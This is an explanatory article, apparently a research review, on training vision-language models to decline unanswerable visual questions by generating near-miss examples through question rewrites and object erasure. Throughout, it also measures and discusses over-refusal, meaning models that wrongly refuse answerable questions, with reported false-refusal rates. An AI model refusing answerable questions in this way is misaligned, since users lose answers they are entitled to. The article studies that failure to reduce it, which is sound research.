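# Training vision-language models to refuse unanswerable questions with synthetic near-miss examples, and the cost in over-refusal

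## Unanswerable visual questions and the two errors a model can make

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text. Its most direct use is visual question answering, in which a person supplies a picture and a question about it, and the model writes an answer. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a red kettle and no toaster. Asked "What colour is the kettle?", a VLM can correctly answer "red". Asked "What colour is the toaster?", it will often answer "silver" just as readily. The second question is unanswerable, meaning that the given image or video does not settle it. The right response is a refusal, which means withholding an answer because the visual evidence does not support one. Many researchers call this abstention or declining.

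The toaster and kettle questions differ by one word, but only the kettle question is answerable. A near-miss example is an unanswerable question-image pair made by slightly changing an answerable one. Researchers now generate thousands of these examples to train vision-language models to refuse. However, a model that has learned to refuse the toaster question may also begin to refuse the kettle question. This is a false refusal, and a high rate of false refusals is called over-refusal.

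Unanswerable visual questions go back at least to VizWiz, a 2018 collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, but a question can be unanswerable even when the image is clear. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, had 50 people watch videos of indoor scenes and write questions they might ask a robot there. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% called for a refusal. The participants had just watched the videos, so people asking about a room they have not seen would probably ask such questions at least as often.

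### Why ordinary training does not teach refusal

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts those into a form the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and outputs one of them. It has no separate mechanism for refusing, so it refuses only if training has made the tokens of a refusal likely for that image and question.

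Training on answerable pairs gives no reason for it to become likely. Each example consists of an image V, a question Q and a recorded answer A, and the usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = average over training examples of −log p(A | Q, V)

Here p(A | Q, V) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) derive two results from this formula. The first is that a model can ignore the image with little increase in loss. The best model that uses the image reaches a loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer given both the question and the image. The best model that ignores the image reaches H(A | Q). The gap between them is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

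Suppose nine in ten of the kettles in the training photographs are silver and the rest are red. A model that reads the picture correctly can reduce its loss on the colour question to zero. A model that ignores the picture and always gives "silver" a 90% probability has an average loss of 0.47 bits per question, less than half the 1 bit it would have if the two colours were equally common. Real test questions can also be predictable without the image. Across ten domains, from chest X-rays to scene text, Ahmed and colleagues found that at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. But the image added about 1 percentage point of accuracy in one domain and 77 in another.

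The other result, which matters more for refusal, is that the loss does not constrain what the model outputs for pairs that never occur in training, because it is an average over training pairs. If no training example joins a toaster question to a kitchen without a toaster, the loss has the same value whatever the model outputs for that combination. Ahmed and colleagues prove this for missing and mismatched images, and the same reasoning covers a changed question. They then assume that the model answers by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question. Most toasters in photographs are silver, so the model would answer "silver". The proof does not depend on this assumption about how networks generalise.

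The claim that training data contain no mismatched pairs is also a simplification, since some training sets include questions about absent objects. But Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) had already made the general complaint in *Certainly Uncertain*, arguing that the usual training recipe rewards a prediction at any level of confidence and that most internet text, including image captions, deals with cases where the answer is certain. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) extend the complaint, as a hypothesis, to the later stages of training, in which developers reward helpful, substantive responses.

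Their measurements of what models do by default are firmer. He and Chen gave models unedited photographs with questions, half of them unanswerable, and did not mention that the models could refuse. Eight open models refused 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three closed models refused 16.3%. Almost none refused an answerable question. When He and Chen asked the same models whether each question was answerable, the open models flagged 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%, but they also rejected 22.8% and 31.6% of the answerable ones. So the models can partly tell the two kinds of question apart when a prompt asks them to, but they then reject more answerable questions than they do by default.

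### Ways in which a question can lack an answer

The toaster is only the simplest case. The same kitchen photograph can fail a question for several reasons:

| Reason | Question | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Absent object | What colour is the toaster? | There is no toaster in the picture |
| False premise | Why is the kettle lying on its side? | The kettle is upright |
| Ambiguous reference | What is on the shelf? | The kitchen has three shelves |
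| Subjective judgement | Is the kettle beautiful? | The answer depends on taste |
| Property a camera cannot record | How warm is the room? | An ordinary photograph does not measure temperature |

Researchers classify unanswerable questions differently. A question about an absent toaster presupposes a toaster, so it is strictly a false-premise question, and Wu and colleagues classify it as one. They have a separate category for questions that need a physical act to answer, such as what a closed box contains. *Semantic Flip* (2026), a method for training robots' VLMs to refuse, includes a test set that separates questions about absent objects from questions about properties that a colour camera cannot determine. Chandu and colleagues sort questions by the source of the uncertainty, which is epistemic if more information would remove it and aleatoric if the matter is inherently unpredictable,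 such as what will happen after the photograph.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which covers text-only language models, distinguishes a context that lacks a needed detail from a question whose intent is unclear. The distinction also applies to questions about pictures, where it affects what would make them answerable. A second photograph might show the colour of a toaster, while a clearer question would establish which shelf the user means. Neither would settle a matter of taste, such as whether a kettle is beautiful.

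Some of these types are much harder for models than others. Wu and colleagues tested six models on questions about videos, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 86.3% of the questions that could not be answered from the observations. It refused 39.7% of the questions with false premises, 15.1% of the questions of taste and only 4.4% of the questions with ambiguous references. Human participants refused at least 88% of every type except questions of taste, of which they refused 75.2%. That lower figure suggests that the "unanswerable" label is less reliable for questions of taste, because some people think "Is the painting beautiful?" deserves an answer.

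This section covers questions that an image cannot answer, not harmful requests. If a VLM is shown a photograph of a stranger's bank card and asked for the number, the picture contains the answer, but the model may still withhold it to protect the card's owner. A test of visual evidence would count that as a false refusal, however sensible it was, so such items do not belong in the test. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise exclude refusals based on policy, safety or copyright, and study questions that have no definitive answer.

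### Near-misses as outliers

Machine learning has an older method for dealing with inputs that the training data leave out. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the ordinary training data and out-of-distribution otherwise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed showing a classifier some out-of-distribution inputs during training, on the bet that it will then detect other kinds it has never met. They call this outlier exposure. For a classifier that sorts images into fixed classes, the training objective has two terms:

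loss = average over ordinary images of −log f(correct class) + λ × average over outliers of the cross-entropy from f to the uniform distribution

Here f is the classifier's list of class probabilities. The first term rewards predicting the right class on ordinary images. The second term rewards spreading the probability evenly across classes when the input is an outlier, and λ sets the weight of this second term (0.5 in the vision experiments). At test time, a low maximum probability suggests that the input is an outlier.

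Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a classifier for ten kinds of everyday objects and animals. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers, then measured the share of ordinary images that were wrongly flagged. Outlier exposure cut that share from 34.9% to 9.5%. A classifier for house numbers also got better at detecting emojis after exposure to photographs of natural scenes.

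Outlier exposure does not fit a VLM as it stands. *Semantic Flip* points out that a VLM takes a question and an image together and writes free text, so it has no fixed list of classes over which to spread the probability. Outlier exposure also needs many outliers, which someone deploying a robot may not have, so *Semantic Flip* makes them from answerable pairs. A question-side change rewrites only the question, and an image-side change edits or replaces only the image. The result is a synthetic out-of-distribution example, a training pair that stands in for inputs missing from ordinary training data. In this case, the pair is out of distribution because its question and image do not support each other.

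Such a pair is an unusual outlier because neither the photograph nor the question is odd by itself. A detector can tell from an emoji alone that it is not a house number, but it cannot tell from a photograph of a kitchen with a red kettle and no toaster that the question will be about a toaster. Suppose we add a photograph of a kitchen with a toaster and no kettle, and ask what colour the kettle is and what colour the toaster is for both photographs. Two of the four pairs are answerable, and each photograph and each question appears in one answerable pair and one unanswerable pair. A classifier that receives only the photograph or only the question will therefore be right half the time, and doing better requires comparing the two.

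The change that makes a question unanswerable should be small. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) observe in *UNK-VQA* that people asked to invent unanswerable questions tend to write irrelevant ones, which take no effort to spot. They instead altered existing question-image pairs and kept the results close to the originals in meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same problem with text. When the outliers differed from the ordinary data in some superficial way, the network could learn that difference, which made it a weaker detector.

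Hendrycks and colleagues also found evidence against training on manufactured outliers. A classifier trained on images with added noise learned to recognise only that noise. Artificial images from a generative network did little better. In the ten-class experiment, the false-alarm share was 37.3% with them, 32.3% for a plain classifier, and 11.8% after fine-tuning on real, varied outliers. Giving extra weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of hard anomalies but slightly hurt detection of crude ones such as noise. These results do not settle the question for VLMs, because they come from small image classifiers and a near-miss keeps most of a real example intact. They are still a good reason to test a trained model on unanswerable questions that were not produced by the procedure that generated its training examples.

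### Counting the two errors

Suppose a test contains 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. The model refuses 80 of the unanswerable ones and 30 of the answerable ones.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable question** | 80 correct refusals | 20 missed unanswerable questions |
| **Answerable question** | 30 false refusals | 70 answered questions |

The bottom right cell includes both correct and incorrect answers. If a model calls the red kettle blue, that answer is still counted there, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

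Five measures summarise the table. They treat refusal as the positive class, meaning the event to detect, as *Semantic Flip* does.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | correct refusals ÷ all unanswerable questions | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | answered answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions | 70 ÷ 100 = 0.70 |
| Precision | correct refusals ÷ all refusals | 80 ÷ 110 = 0.73 |
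| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) ÷ 2 | 0.75 |

Specificity is one minus the false-refusal rate, so a false-refusal rate of 0.30 gives a specificity of 0.70. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls sharply when either is low. It ignores the 70 answerable questions that the model answered. A model that refused all 200 questions would still have an F1 of 0.67, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50.

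Papers use different names for these measures. He and Chen call specificity "answerable recall", and their eight open models averaged 100.0% on it. With a recall of 11.4%, this gives a balanced accuracy of 55.7%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The models' average F1 was 19.4%.

All of these numbers depend on what counts as a refusal. "There is no toaster in this picture" is clearly one, while "I'm not sure, but it looks silver" is harder to classify. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with physics questions about videos, counts a hedged response as an answer if it eventually commits to one. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention more broadly, to include responses that communicate uncertainty or caveats. If 10 of the 80 refusals in the example were hedges that committed to an answer, the *TRAPSBench* rule would lower recall from 0.80 to 0.70 without any change in the model. Researchers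 usually have another language model classify the responses, and it can make mistakes. The one Kirichenko and colleagues used was right on 88% of the responses they had labelled by hand.

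## Making unanswerable examples by changing the question

The crudest question-side change is to pair an image with a question written for another image. *Toward Unsupervised Realistic Visual Question Answering* (2023) says earlier datasets were built this way. A photograph of a kitchen might be paired with "What breed is the dog?", which is unanswerable but not a near-miss. The 2023 paper uses two methods to get closer. The first searches existing questions for ones that CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, rates as a good fit for the picture. The second takes a question and changes a phrase that names an object, an attribute or a relation. Human annotators then confirmed that the resulting questions were unanswerable.

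That dataset was used only for testing. Training usually needs more examples, so researchers have tried to automate more of the writing. The difficulty with every method is making a change that is small but still leaves the question unanswerable. The examples below show how each method does this, starting from the question "What colour is the kettle?" about the photograph of the kitchen with a red kettle and no toaster.

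### Swapping a noun or negating a verb

Guo and colleagues made *UNK-VQA* from VQA v2, a widely used set of questions about everyday photographs. They first discarded questions with yes-or-no answers, because a change to one of these often just flips the answer. "Is the kettle red?" can become "Is the kettle blue?", and the answer is simply "no". For the remaining questions, the main change swaps one noun:

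1. A program finds the nouns in the question and picks one of them.
2. It looks up the nearest neighbours of that noun in GloVe, a table that assigns each word a list of numbers so that words with similar contexts lie close together.
3. It substitutes each neighbour in turn, leaving out mere variants such as plurals.
4. GPT-2-Large, an older language model, scores each new question, and the program drops those that read unnaturally.

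In their own example, "bridge" becomes "tunnel". Step 4 is there because a swap can produce a sentence nobody would write, and a model could then learn to refuse odd sentences without looking at the picture. The score of a question Q with words w₁, w₂, … is

S(Q) = −Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that GPT-2-Large gives each word after the ones before it. An unlikely sentence has a high score. The changed question Q′ stays if

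S(Q′) − S(Q) ≤ 0.4

With natural logarithms, the new question must be at least e^−0.4, or 67%, as probable as the original, which is a strict test. However, Guo and colleagues also describe the filter as removing questions with high perplexity, a measure that normally uses a per-word average. If their program averages the scores, a ten-word question could pass even if it were about 55 times less probable than the original. Either way, the filter tests only the wording. GPT-2-Large does not receive the picture, so its score doesn't measure whether the new question is unanswerable.

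The kettle question might become "What colour is the teapot?" This is a very near miss, since only one word has changed and a kitchen could plausibly contain a teapot. But the same closeness makes the "unanswerable" label unreliable. Words that appear in similar contexts often name things kept in the same places, so there may well be a teapot on the counter. A viewer may also take "teapot" to mean the kettle and answer "red".

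Guo and colleagues therefore had at least three crowd workers judge each changed question, and took the majority view. He and Chen counted 2,519 unanswerable questions among the 4,936 with a swapped noun, so a swap alone removes the answer only about half the time. The rest stayed in the dataset as answerable examples, which helps because swapped nouns then appear under both labels and do not reveal the label.

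The other way *UNK-VQA* changes questions is by negating the verb. A program parses the grammar, then turns "is" into "is not" or puts "did not" before the main verb. If neither works, it looks for a negative word such as "never" and removes it. The kettle question becomes "What colour is not the kettle?" Blue, green and yellow are all correct, so the question has too many answers, whereas the teapot question has none. The wording is close to the original, but few people would ask it. Some negated questions also still have a single answer. If the photograph shows two mugs and only one is on the shelf, "Which mug is not on the shelf?" has one answer. The workers judged 529 of 959 negated questions unanswerable.

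Awkward wording seems to have remained a problem despite the filter. Across all of *UNK-VQA*, including the examples made by changing the image, workers who marked a question as unanswerable chose from four reasons, most often that the question was unclear. A model trained on such examples may learn to refuse confusing questions without learning to notice when an object is missing from the image, such as a teapot from a kitchen.

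*PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test of how VLMs handle misleading questions, avoids clumsy grammar by filling in templates. Its false-premise questions name an absent object, often alongside a present one, as in "Is the toaster to the left or to the right of the kettle?" when the image has a kettle but no toaster. Other templates ask which object looks larger, or whether the absent object is in the upper or lower half of the image. This method takes very little work, and the labels are correct as long as the list of objects in the image is correct. Questions that pair an absent object with a present one are also fairly near misses, because they are partly about something in the image. But every question concerns position or size, so a model trained on them could learn to refuse that kind of comparison and little else.

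### Writing questions from a caption or a picture

A language model can write more varied questions than a word-swapping program if it is given a description of the picture. Chandu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the captions of about 15,000 images from DOCCI, a collection of photographs that each have a detailed paragraph written by a person. For each caption, GPT-4 wrote an unanswerable question, an answerable question, and an answer to each.

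The prompt covers one type of uncertainty at a time. It contains a definition of the type, worked examples and an output format. These are some of the examples:

| Type | Unanswerable question | Answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How many calories in this meal? | Which cuisine is the meal? |
| Complexity | How many tree leaves are seen in the image? | How many animal legs are present? |
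| Temporal | Are the two people riding the horses going to fall? | Has the race started? |
| Ambiguity | What is the giraffe doing? | Where are the people sitting? |

The ambiguity example contains a mistake. Its caption describes two giraffes in a zoo and no people, but the question is "Where are the people sitting?" and the answer is that they are on elephants' backs. The question and answer belong to a different caption. So the prompt meant to teach GPT-4 the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions labels an unanswerable one as answerable. This may not have done much harm, since the prompt's second example is correct, but it shows how easily a wrong label can enter the process before any questions are generated.

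How similar the two questions in a pair are depends on the type. For the knowledge and temporal types, Chandu and colleagues told GPT-4 to make them "as similar to each other as possible". The prompts for the other two types required only that the answerable question have a convoluted framing and a clear answer, so the two questions may have little in common besides the picture. Every picture still occurs with both labels, so a model can't predict the label from the picture alone. Nothing similar prevents it from predicting the label from the wording, because each question occurs only once.

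This recipe starts from a caption rather than an existing question. Given a caption that mentions a red kettle on a stove, GPT-4 might write "How much did the kettle cost?" and pair it with "What is the kettle used for?" The cost question is a near miss in a different sense from the teapot question, because the kettle is in the photograph but its price usually isn't. The label is wrong, though, if the kettle has a price tag that the caption leaves out, and even a long caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

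The knowledge type has a further problem, because GPT-4 is instructed to avoid anything that would be hard to find out even with outside knowledge, such as the exact time or what someone is thinking. This excludes many of the most clearly unanswerable questions and keeps those that a well-informed model might answer. For example, a photograph is not enough to determine how many calories a lunch contains, but someone who asks would probably prefer an estimate to a refusal.

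This method can produce large datasets. Chandu and colleagues report collecting around 110,000 questions from captions, and their table of the finished dataset lists about 97,000, half of them unanswerable.

In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4o the picture itself, without a caption. They asked for two questions per image, one that made a false assumption about something in the picture and one that needed information the picture did not provide. For the kitchen, these might be "Why is the kettle lying on its side?" and "Who bought the kettle?" GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each, beginning with "Sorry".

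The false-assumption question is a nearer miss than the question about the buyer, because a model has to look at the kettle to reject it. The model that writes it must also recognize that the kettle is upright. If GPT-4o misreads the picture, its question may contradict a detail that isn't in the picture, or the assumption it meant to be false may be true.

Wang and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a second pass. They gave GPT-4o the image and question again and asked whether the question concerned something not shown, contained an incorrect premise, or required information the image lacks. They dropped a question if all three answers were "no". Since the same model writes and checks the questions, it could make the same mistake twice. They also dropped any question that the model they planned to train already refused.

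When Wang and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that anyone can download, it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o, an expensive commercial model. A smaller VLM refused 76.0% of the unanswerable questions in a VizWiz test when fine-tuned with the GPT-4o questions, and 74.5% when fine-tuned with the Qwen questions.

### Rewriting a question without seeing the video

*Semantic Flip* gives the model that writes the questions less information. Its question-side method, Q-FLIP, starts from answerable questions about videos of indoor scenes, taken from the training split of Wu and colleagues' robot benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only language model, is told to rewrite one question at a time, without any frames or a caption. A VLM later processes the new question together with the video for training.

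There are two variants. The coarse variant asks for a natural, grammatical question that the original scene cannot answer, without giving any reason why it should be unanswerable. The fine variant makes three separate calls for each original question, one for each of three strategies. Here is how the kettle question might come out:

| Instruction | Possible result | How near a miss | When the label is wrong |
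|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: no stated reason | What brand is the kettle? | Very near: same object, different detail | The video shows a logo |
| Fine, ambiguous reference: replace the main noun with a generic term | What colour is the appliance? | Very near: one word changes | The kettle is the only appliance |
| Fine, false premise: contradict the scene | What colour is the kettle in the sink? | Very near: only the location is new | The kettle is in the sink |
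| Fine, subjective judgement: ask about taste, comfort or mood | How pretty is the kettle? | Less near: the wording alone suggests a refusal | Someone thinks the question deserves an answer |

The rewriter cannot check that its new question is unanswerable, and the risk of error depends on the strategy. A question of taste is unanswerable whatever the video shows. An ambiguous reference works if several objects fit the description, which is fairly likely in a furnished room. A false premise is the riskiest strategy, because the instruction suggests asking about an object "placed somewhere it is not" and the rewriter has no information about where objects are.

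The rewriter does have one clue, the original question. Because "What colour is the kettle?" is answerable, the video must show a kettle, so a rewritten question that presupposes there is no kettle is sure to have a false premise. But the prompt contains no instruction to use this clue.

The rewriter samples its words with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7, choosing among the likeliest words that together make up 90% of the probability), so it can produce different rewrites of the same question. Each result then goes through five filters:

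1. The output must contain a single question on its first non-empty line.
2. The question must be 5 to 35 tokens long.
3. Its word overlap with the original must be below 0.7.
4. In the fine variant, the question must match a text pattern for its strategy.
5. One author reads a random 5% of the questions to look for obvious failures, such as questions that are still answerable. More than 92% passed.

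Filtering left 3,303 questions for training. The first four filters check only form, so a question that the video answers can pass all four. The fifth can find such a question only if it falls in the 5% sample, so at best it shows whether the prompts are working.

Oddly, the overlap filter can keep a question that replaces a word and remove one that adds a phrase. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that two questions share divided by the number of different tokens in the two together. If we count each word as a token and ignore punctuation, "What colour is the kettle?" and "What colour is the appliance?" share four words out of six, an overlap of 0.67, which just passes. "What colour is the kettle in the sink?" shares five words out of seven with the first question, an overlap of 0.71, so the filter removes it.

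If a question has n different words and the rewriter replaces one with a new word, the overlap is (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1), which is below 0.7 only if n is 5 or less. The filter would therefore reject a swap like "bridge" for "tunnel" in all but the shortest questions. Removing near-duplicates makes sense when a careless rewriter might return the original question with a trivial change, but it also discards many of the best near-misses, because a near-miss is a near-duplicate with a different answer.

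### Cost, variety, naturalness and lists of reasons

Judging by the published prompts and examples, the recipes compare as follows:

| Recipe | Writer works from | Main cost | Variety | Naturalness | List of refusal types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun swap and negation (Guo and colleagues) | The question | Crowd workers | Two kinds of change | Often awkward | None |
| Templates (*PVFH-Bench*) | A list of objects | A reliable object list | Very low | Grammatical but stiff | One type |
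| Caption pairs (Chandu and colleagues) | A human-written caption | Captions and GPT-4 | High | Mostly good | Four types |
| Questions from the picture (Wang and colleagues) | The picture | Two passes of a large VLM | Fairly high | Good | Two types |
| Q-FLIP coarse (*Semantic Flip*) | The question | One call to a small model | Left to the rewriter | Good | None |
| Q-FLIP fine (*Semantic Flip*) | The question | Three calls to a small model | Three strategies | Good | Three types |

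A list of refusal types ensures that the examples cover more than one reason for refusing. But someone has to know the reasons in advance, and users will ask questions that are unanswerable for other reasons. The coarse variant of Q-FLIP does not need such a list, while the fine variant takes its three strategies from the benchmark later used to test it. *Semantic Flip* nevertheless uses the fine variant by default because it targets categories that people can interpret. *Semantic Flip* leaves the benchmark's other two types out of the fine variant to test whether the training carries over to them.

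The coarse prompt, which has no list of strategies, does not guarantee variety, because the rewriter could ask about brands every time. The fine variant tries each strategy on every question, but a third of its calls therefore ask for questions about taste, the type that human participants in Wu and colleagues' study were least willing to refuse. Classifiers trained on the two variants' examples were of about the same overall quality.

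The differences in resources are harder to judge, because each recipe needs different ones. *UNK-VQA* needed almost no computing to write its questions, but more than 4,000 people to label them. Caption pairs required calls to GPT-4 and 15,000 careful descriptions that somebody had already paid for. Q-FLIP best suits someone with a robot and a few hundred videos, who will not have such descriptions. According to the project page for *Semantic Flip*, the whole pipeline, including the image-side changes and the training of the classifier, runs on a single 48 GB graphics card with open models.

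Much of this saving comes from not checking each question against the video. He and Chen did check, using far more capable models than Q-FLIP does. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters wrote questions for DOCCI photographs, and another Qwen model compared the unanswerable candidates with the pictures. It accepted 926 of 4,066, or fewer than one in four. These candidates may have been unusually difficult to get right, because He and Chen had already removed the questions whose wording made the label easy to predict.

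## Making unanswerable examples by changing the image

Changing the image can also make a question unanswerable without changing its wording. If someone erases the red kettle from the kitchen photograph, "What colour is the kettle?" no longer has an answer. The question reads as naturally as before, and because it appears in both answerable and unanswerable examples, its wording does not reveal the label.

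The drawback is that these edits mostly produce questions about absent objects. Erasing the kettle doesn't make a factual question subjective. An editor could add a second kettle to make "the kettle" ambiguous, but the training recipes below only remove objects or replace the whole image.

### Erasing an object and filling the hole

The usual method has four steps:

1. Identify the object that the question depends on, which here is the kettle.
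2. Locate it with an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in a picture. A segmentation model can then trace the object's outline. The pixels inside the box or outline form the mask.
3. Widen the mask a little, so that it includes the object's edges.
4. Delete the pixels under the mask and fill the hole by inpainting, which means generating new pixels that fit the surroundings.

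Chandu and colleagues used this method for the part of their dataset that does not come from captions. For photographs from VQA v2, they gave GPT-4 a question and its answer, without the picture, and asked which object's removal would make the question unanswerable. Given "What is the color of the car?" and "red", GPT-4 should return "red car". It should return "na" in three situations:

- The question concerns the whole picture, such as whether it shows day or night.
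- The rest of the picture would still give the answer. If an edit removed the floor under a woman, a viewer would still conclude that she was standing on a floor.
- Nobody needs the picture to answer, as with "Glasses assist in helping what organ?"

Grounded-SAM, which combines a detector with a segmentation model, then located the object and produced the mask. Chandu and colleagues accepted any box with a confidence score of at least 0.3 out of 1. A low threshold suits this task because missing the kettle would make the "unanswerable" label wrong, while also marking a nearby pan would make the edit larger than necessary but leave the label correct. They widened each mask by roughly 10 pixels on each side and passed it to LaMa, an inpainting model from 2021.

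Finally, Chandu and colleagues gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, both the original and edited pictures. It wrote a new question that could be answered from the original but not from the edited version. They told it to avoid yes-or-no questions, since "Is there a kettle?" still has an answer after the edit. *BEAF* (2024), a test built from photographs before and after an object's removal, uses that kind of question, so it measures whether a model notices the change rather than whether it refuses.

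Writing the question last lets GPT-4V fit it to what actually changed in the picture. If LaMa erased the stove along with the kettle, GPT-4V could write a question about the stove. But the instructions also count a question as unanswerable if the answer for the edited picture is "Nothing", and give the example "What is on the man's head" when the man is bareheaded. Most people would call "Nothing" a correct answer. The model that judges refusals in the evaluation also counts "Nothing" as a refusal, so the score does not separate a model that recognized the man was bareheaded from one that declined to answer.

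Chandu and colleagues made more examples from GQA, a dataset in which each image comes with a scene graph, a list of its objects and the relations between them. A program identified the object from the scene graph, without GPT-4, then found every other object with the same label and erased them all. The question stayed the same, and the new answer was a stock refusal such as "I don't know" or a statement that the object was not in the image. In total, the training set has about 38,200 edited images, each matched with an unedited one.

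*Semantic Flip* does something similar with video. Its image-side method, V-FLIP, keeps the original question and removes the object from the robot's recording:

1. spaCy, a program that analyses grammar, extracts the target noun phrase from the question.
2. Grounding-DINO, a detector that accepts a written description of what to find, locates the object across the video frames.
3. LaMa fills the located regions.
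4. The question and the edited video become a training pair labelled as one to refuse.

This takes less computing than the GPT-4 recipe because no step uses a large language model. The project page for *Semantic Flip*, *Knowing when to say "I don't know"* (2026), lists the "tiny" version of Grounding-DINO. *Semantic Flip* does not mention a segmentation model, so V-FLIP presumably erases the whole box around the kettle, including some of the wall behind it.

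The grammatical step is weaker than asking GPT-4 because it uses only the question. That works for "What colour is the kettle?", which names the kettle. But if the question is "What is on the counter?" and the answer is "a kettle", the only object the question names is the counter. If V-FLIP erases the counter and leaves the kettle, a viewer can still work out the answer. GPT-4 receives the answer too, so it can choose to erase the kettle.

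V-FLIP also produced far fewer examples than the question-side method. The largest set *Semantic Flip* used in its experiments on robot questions had 198 edited videos, compared with 3,303 rewritten questions. A rewriter can produce several versions of one question, but a question about a kettle gives V-FLIP only one object to remove.

### Black masks, copied patches and replacement pictures

Guo and colleagues used simpler edits in *UNK-VQA*. A program compares the nouns in the question and its answer with the names of the objects detected in the image. If an object matches, the program either blacks it out by setting its pixels to zero or covers it using copy-move. Copy-move takes a randomly chosen, irrelevant part of the image, such as the floor, and pastes a rescaled copy over the object.

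Black masks produced the highest share of unanswerable questions of any change in *UNK-VQA*, including the noun swaps and negations, probably because a black patch removes everything under it and a generated filling may not. But neither the patch nor the pasted floor looks natural, so these examples are obviously fake even though their content is a near-miss.

The remaining change replaces the whole picture. Guo and colleagues point out that a random replacement would be too easy to spot. A very similar picture has the opposite problem, because it might contain a kettle too. They therefore chose the replacement in two stages. CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, can also compare pictures with each other, and it selected the 50 most similar to the original. A program then gave each of the 50 a semantic overlap score:

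s = α × |O ∩ O′| ÷ |O′| + |C ∩ O′| ÷ |O′|

O is the set of objects detected in the original picture, O′ is the set detected in the candidate, and C is the set of nouns in the question and answer. The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, and ∩ denotes the members that two sets share. The first term is the share of the candidate's objects that also occur in the original, and the second is the share that the question or answer mentions. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two terms, but Guo and colleagues do not give its value. Candidates with lower scores are more likely to become the replacement.

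Suppose the detector finds a kettle, a stove, a sink and a cupboard in the original kitchen, and the question is about the kettle's colour. Here are three candidates, scored with α = 1:

| Candidate | Objects detected | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen without a kettle | Stove, sink, cupboard, fridge, toaster | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 | 0 ÷ 5 = 0 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen with a silver kettle | Kettle, stove, table, chair | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
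| Dining room | Table, chair, plate, lamp | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 | 0 |

The score correctly ranks the kitchen without a kettle ahead of the one with a silver kettle. But it ranks the dining room, which is the least similar to the original, ahead of both, because the first term penalises every shared object, including the stove and sink that make the kettle-free kitchen a good near-miss. Only the CLIP stage keeps the replacement close to the original.

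The ranking of the two kitchens also depends on α. If α is above 2.5, the kitchen with the silver kettle gets the lower score, and the question has an answer again. Crowded pictures are also risky because, with α = 1, a kettle among 20 detected objects adds only 0.10 to the score, 0.05 through each term. It would be safer to reject every candidate that contains a kettle and then choose the most similar of those left.

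### When the answer survives the edit

*UNK-VQA* had human labels, so a failed edit could become an answerable example. Guo and colleagues examined the pairs that workers still considered answerable across all five types of change, including changes to the question. The original answer was still correct in 35.7% of these pairs. In another 43.6%, the correct answer was now the one that BLIP, an older VLM, gave for the changed pair. So a failed change often gives the question a new answer, as when the replacement kitchen has a silver kettle.

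Most pipelines label their training examples automatically, so a failed edit becomes a wrong label. Chandu and colleagues made 6,000 test examples from VQA v2 pictures, and when one of them checked the examples, about 1,200 were invalid. This count includes examples with unedited pictures, which could be invalid because GPT-4V's question was faulty. They did not check the training examples this way, so a similar share may be wrong.

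Video gives the detector more chances to fail. Suppose it finds the kettle in 95% of frames, its errors are independent, and the kettle is visible in 20 frames. The chance that it finds the kettle every time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one frame still shows a red kettle is about 64%. If the VLM receives that frame, the question is answerable. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. A kettle that is easy to find in one frame is probably easy to find in the next. *Semantic Flip* gives no rate for these misses, but it acknowledges that V-FLIP depends on the quality of the detector and the inpainter.

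A detector can also find the object but miss its traces. A steel splashback may still show the reflection of a red kettle after the kettle has been removed. *BEAF* gives the example of a cat's tail left in the picture, from which a person or a model can infer that there was a cat. Such a trace makes the "unanswerable" label wrong only if it answers the question. The tail may show the cat's colour but not whether its eyes were open. An example in the prompt that Chandu and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 carries the same risk. The question is "What objects are reflected?", the answer is "trees", and the object to remove is also "trees". If Grounded-SAM marks the trees but not their reflection, the answer is still in the picture.

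A second instance of the object causes a different error. If the image also contains a silver kettle, erasing the red one changes the answer from "red" to "silver". Removing everything with the same label, as Chandu and colleagues did with GQA, prevents this as long as the labels are complete and consistent. If an annotator labelled the silver kettle a "pot", it would stay in the image.

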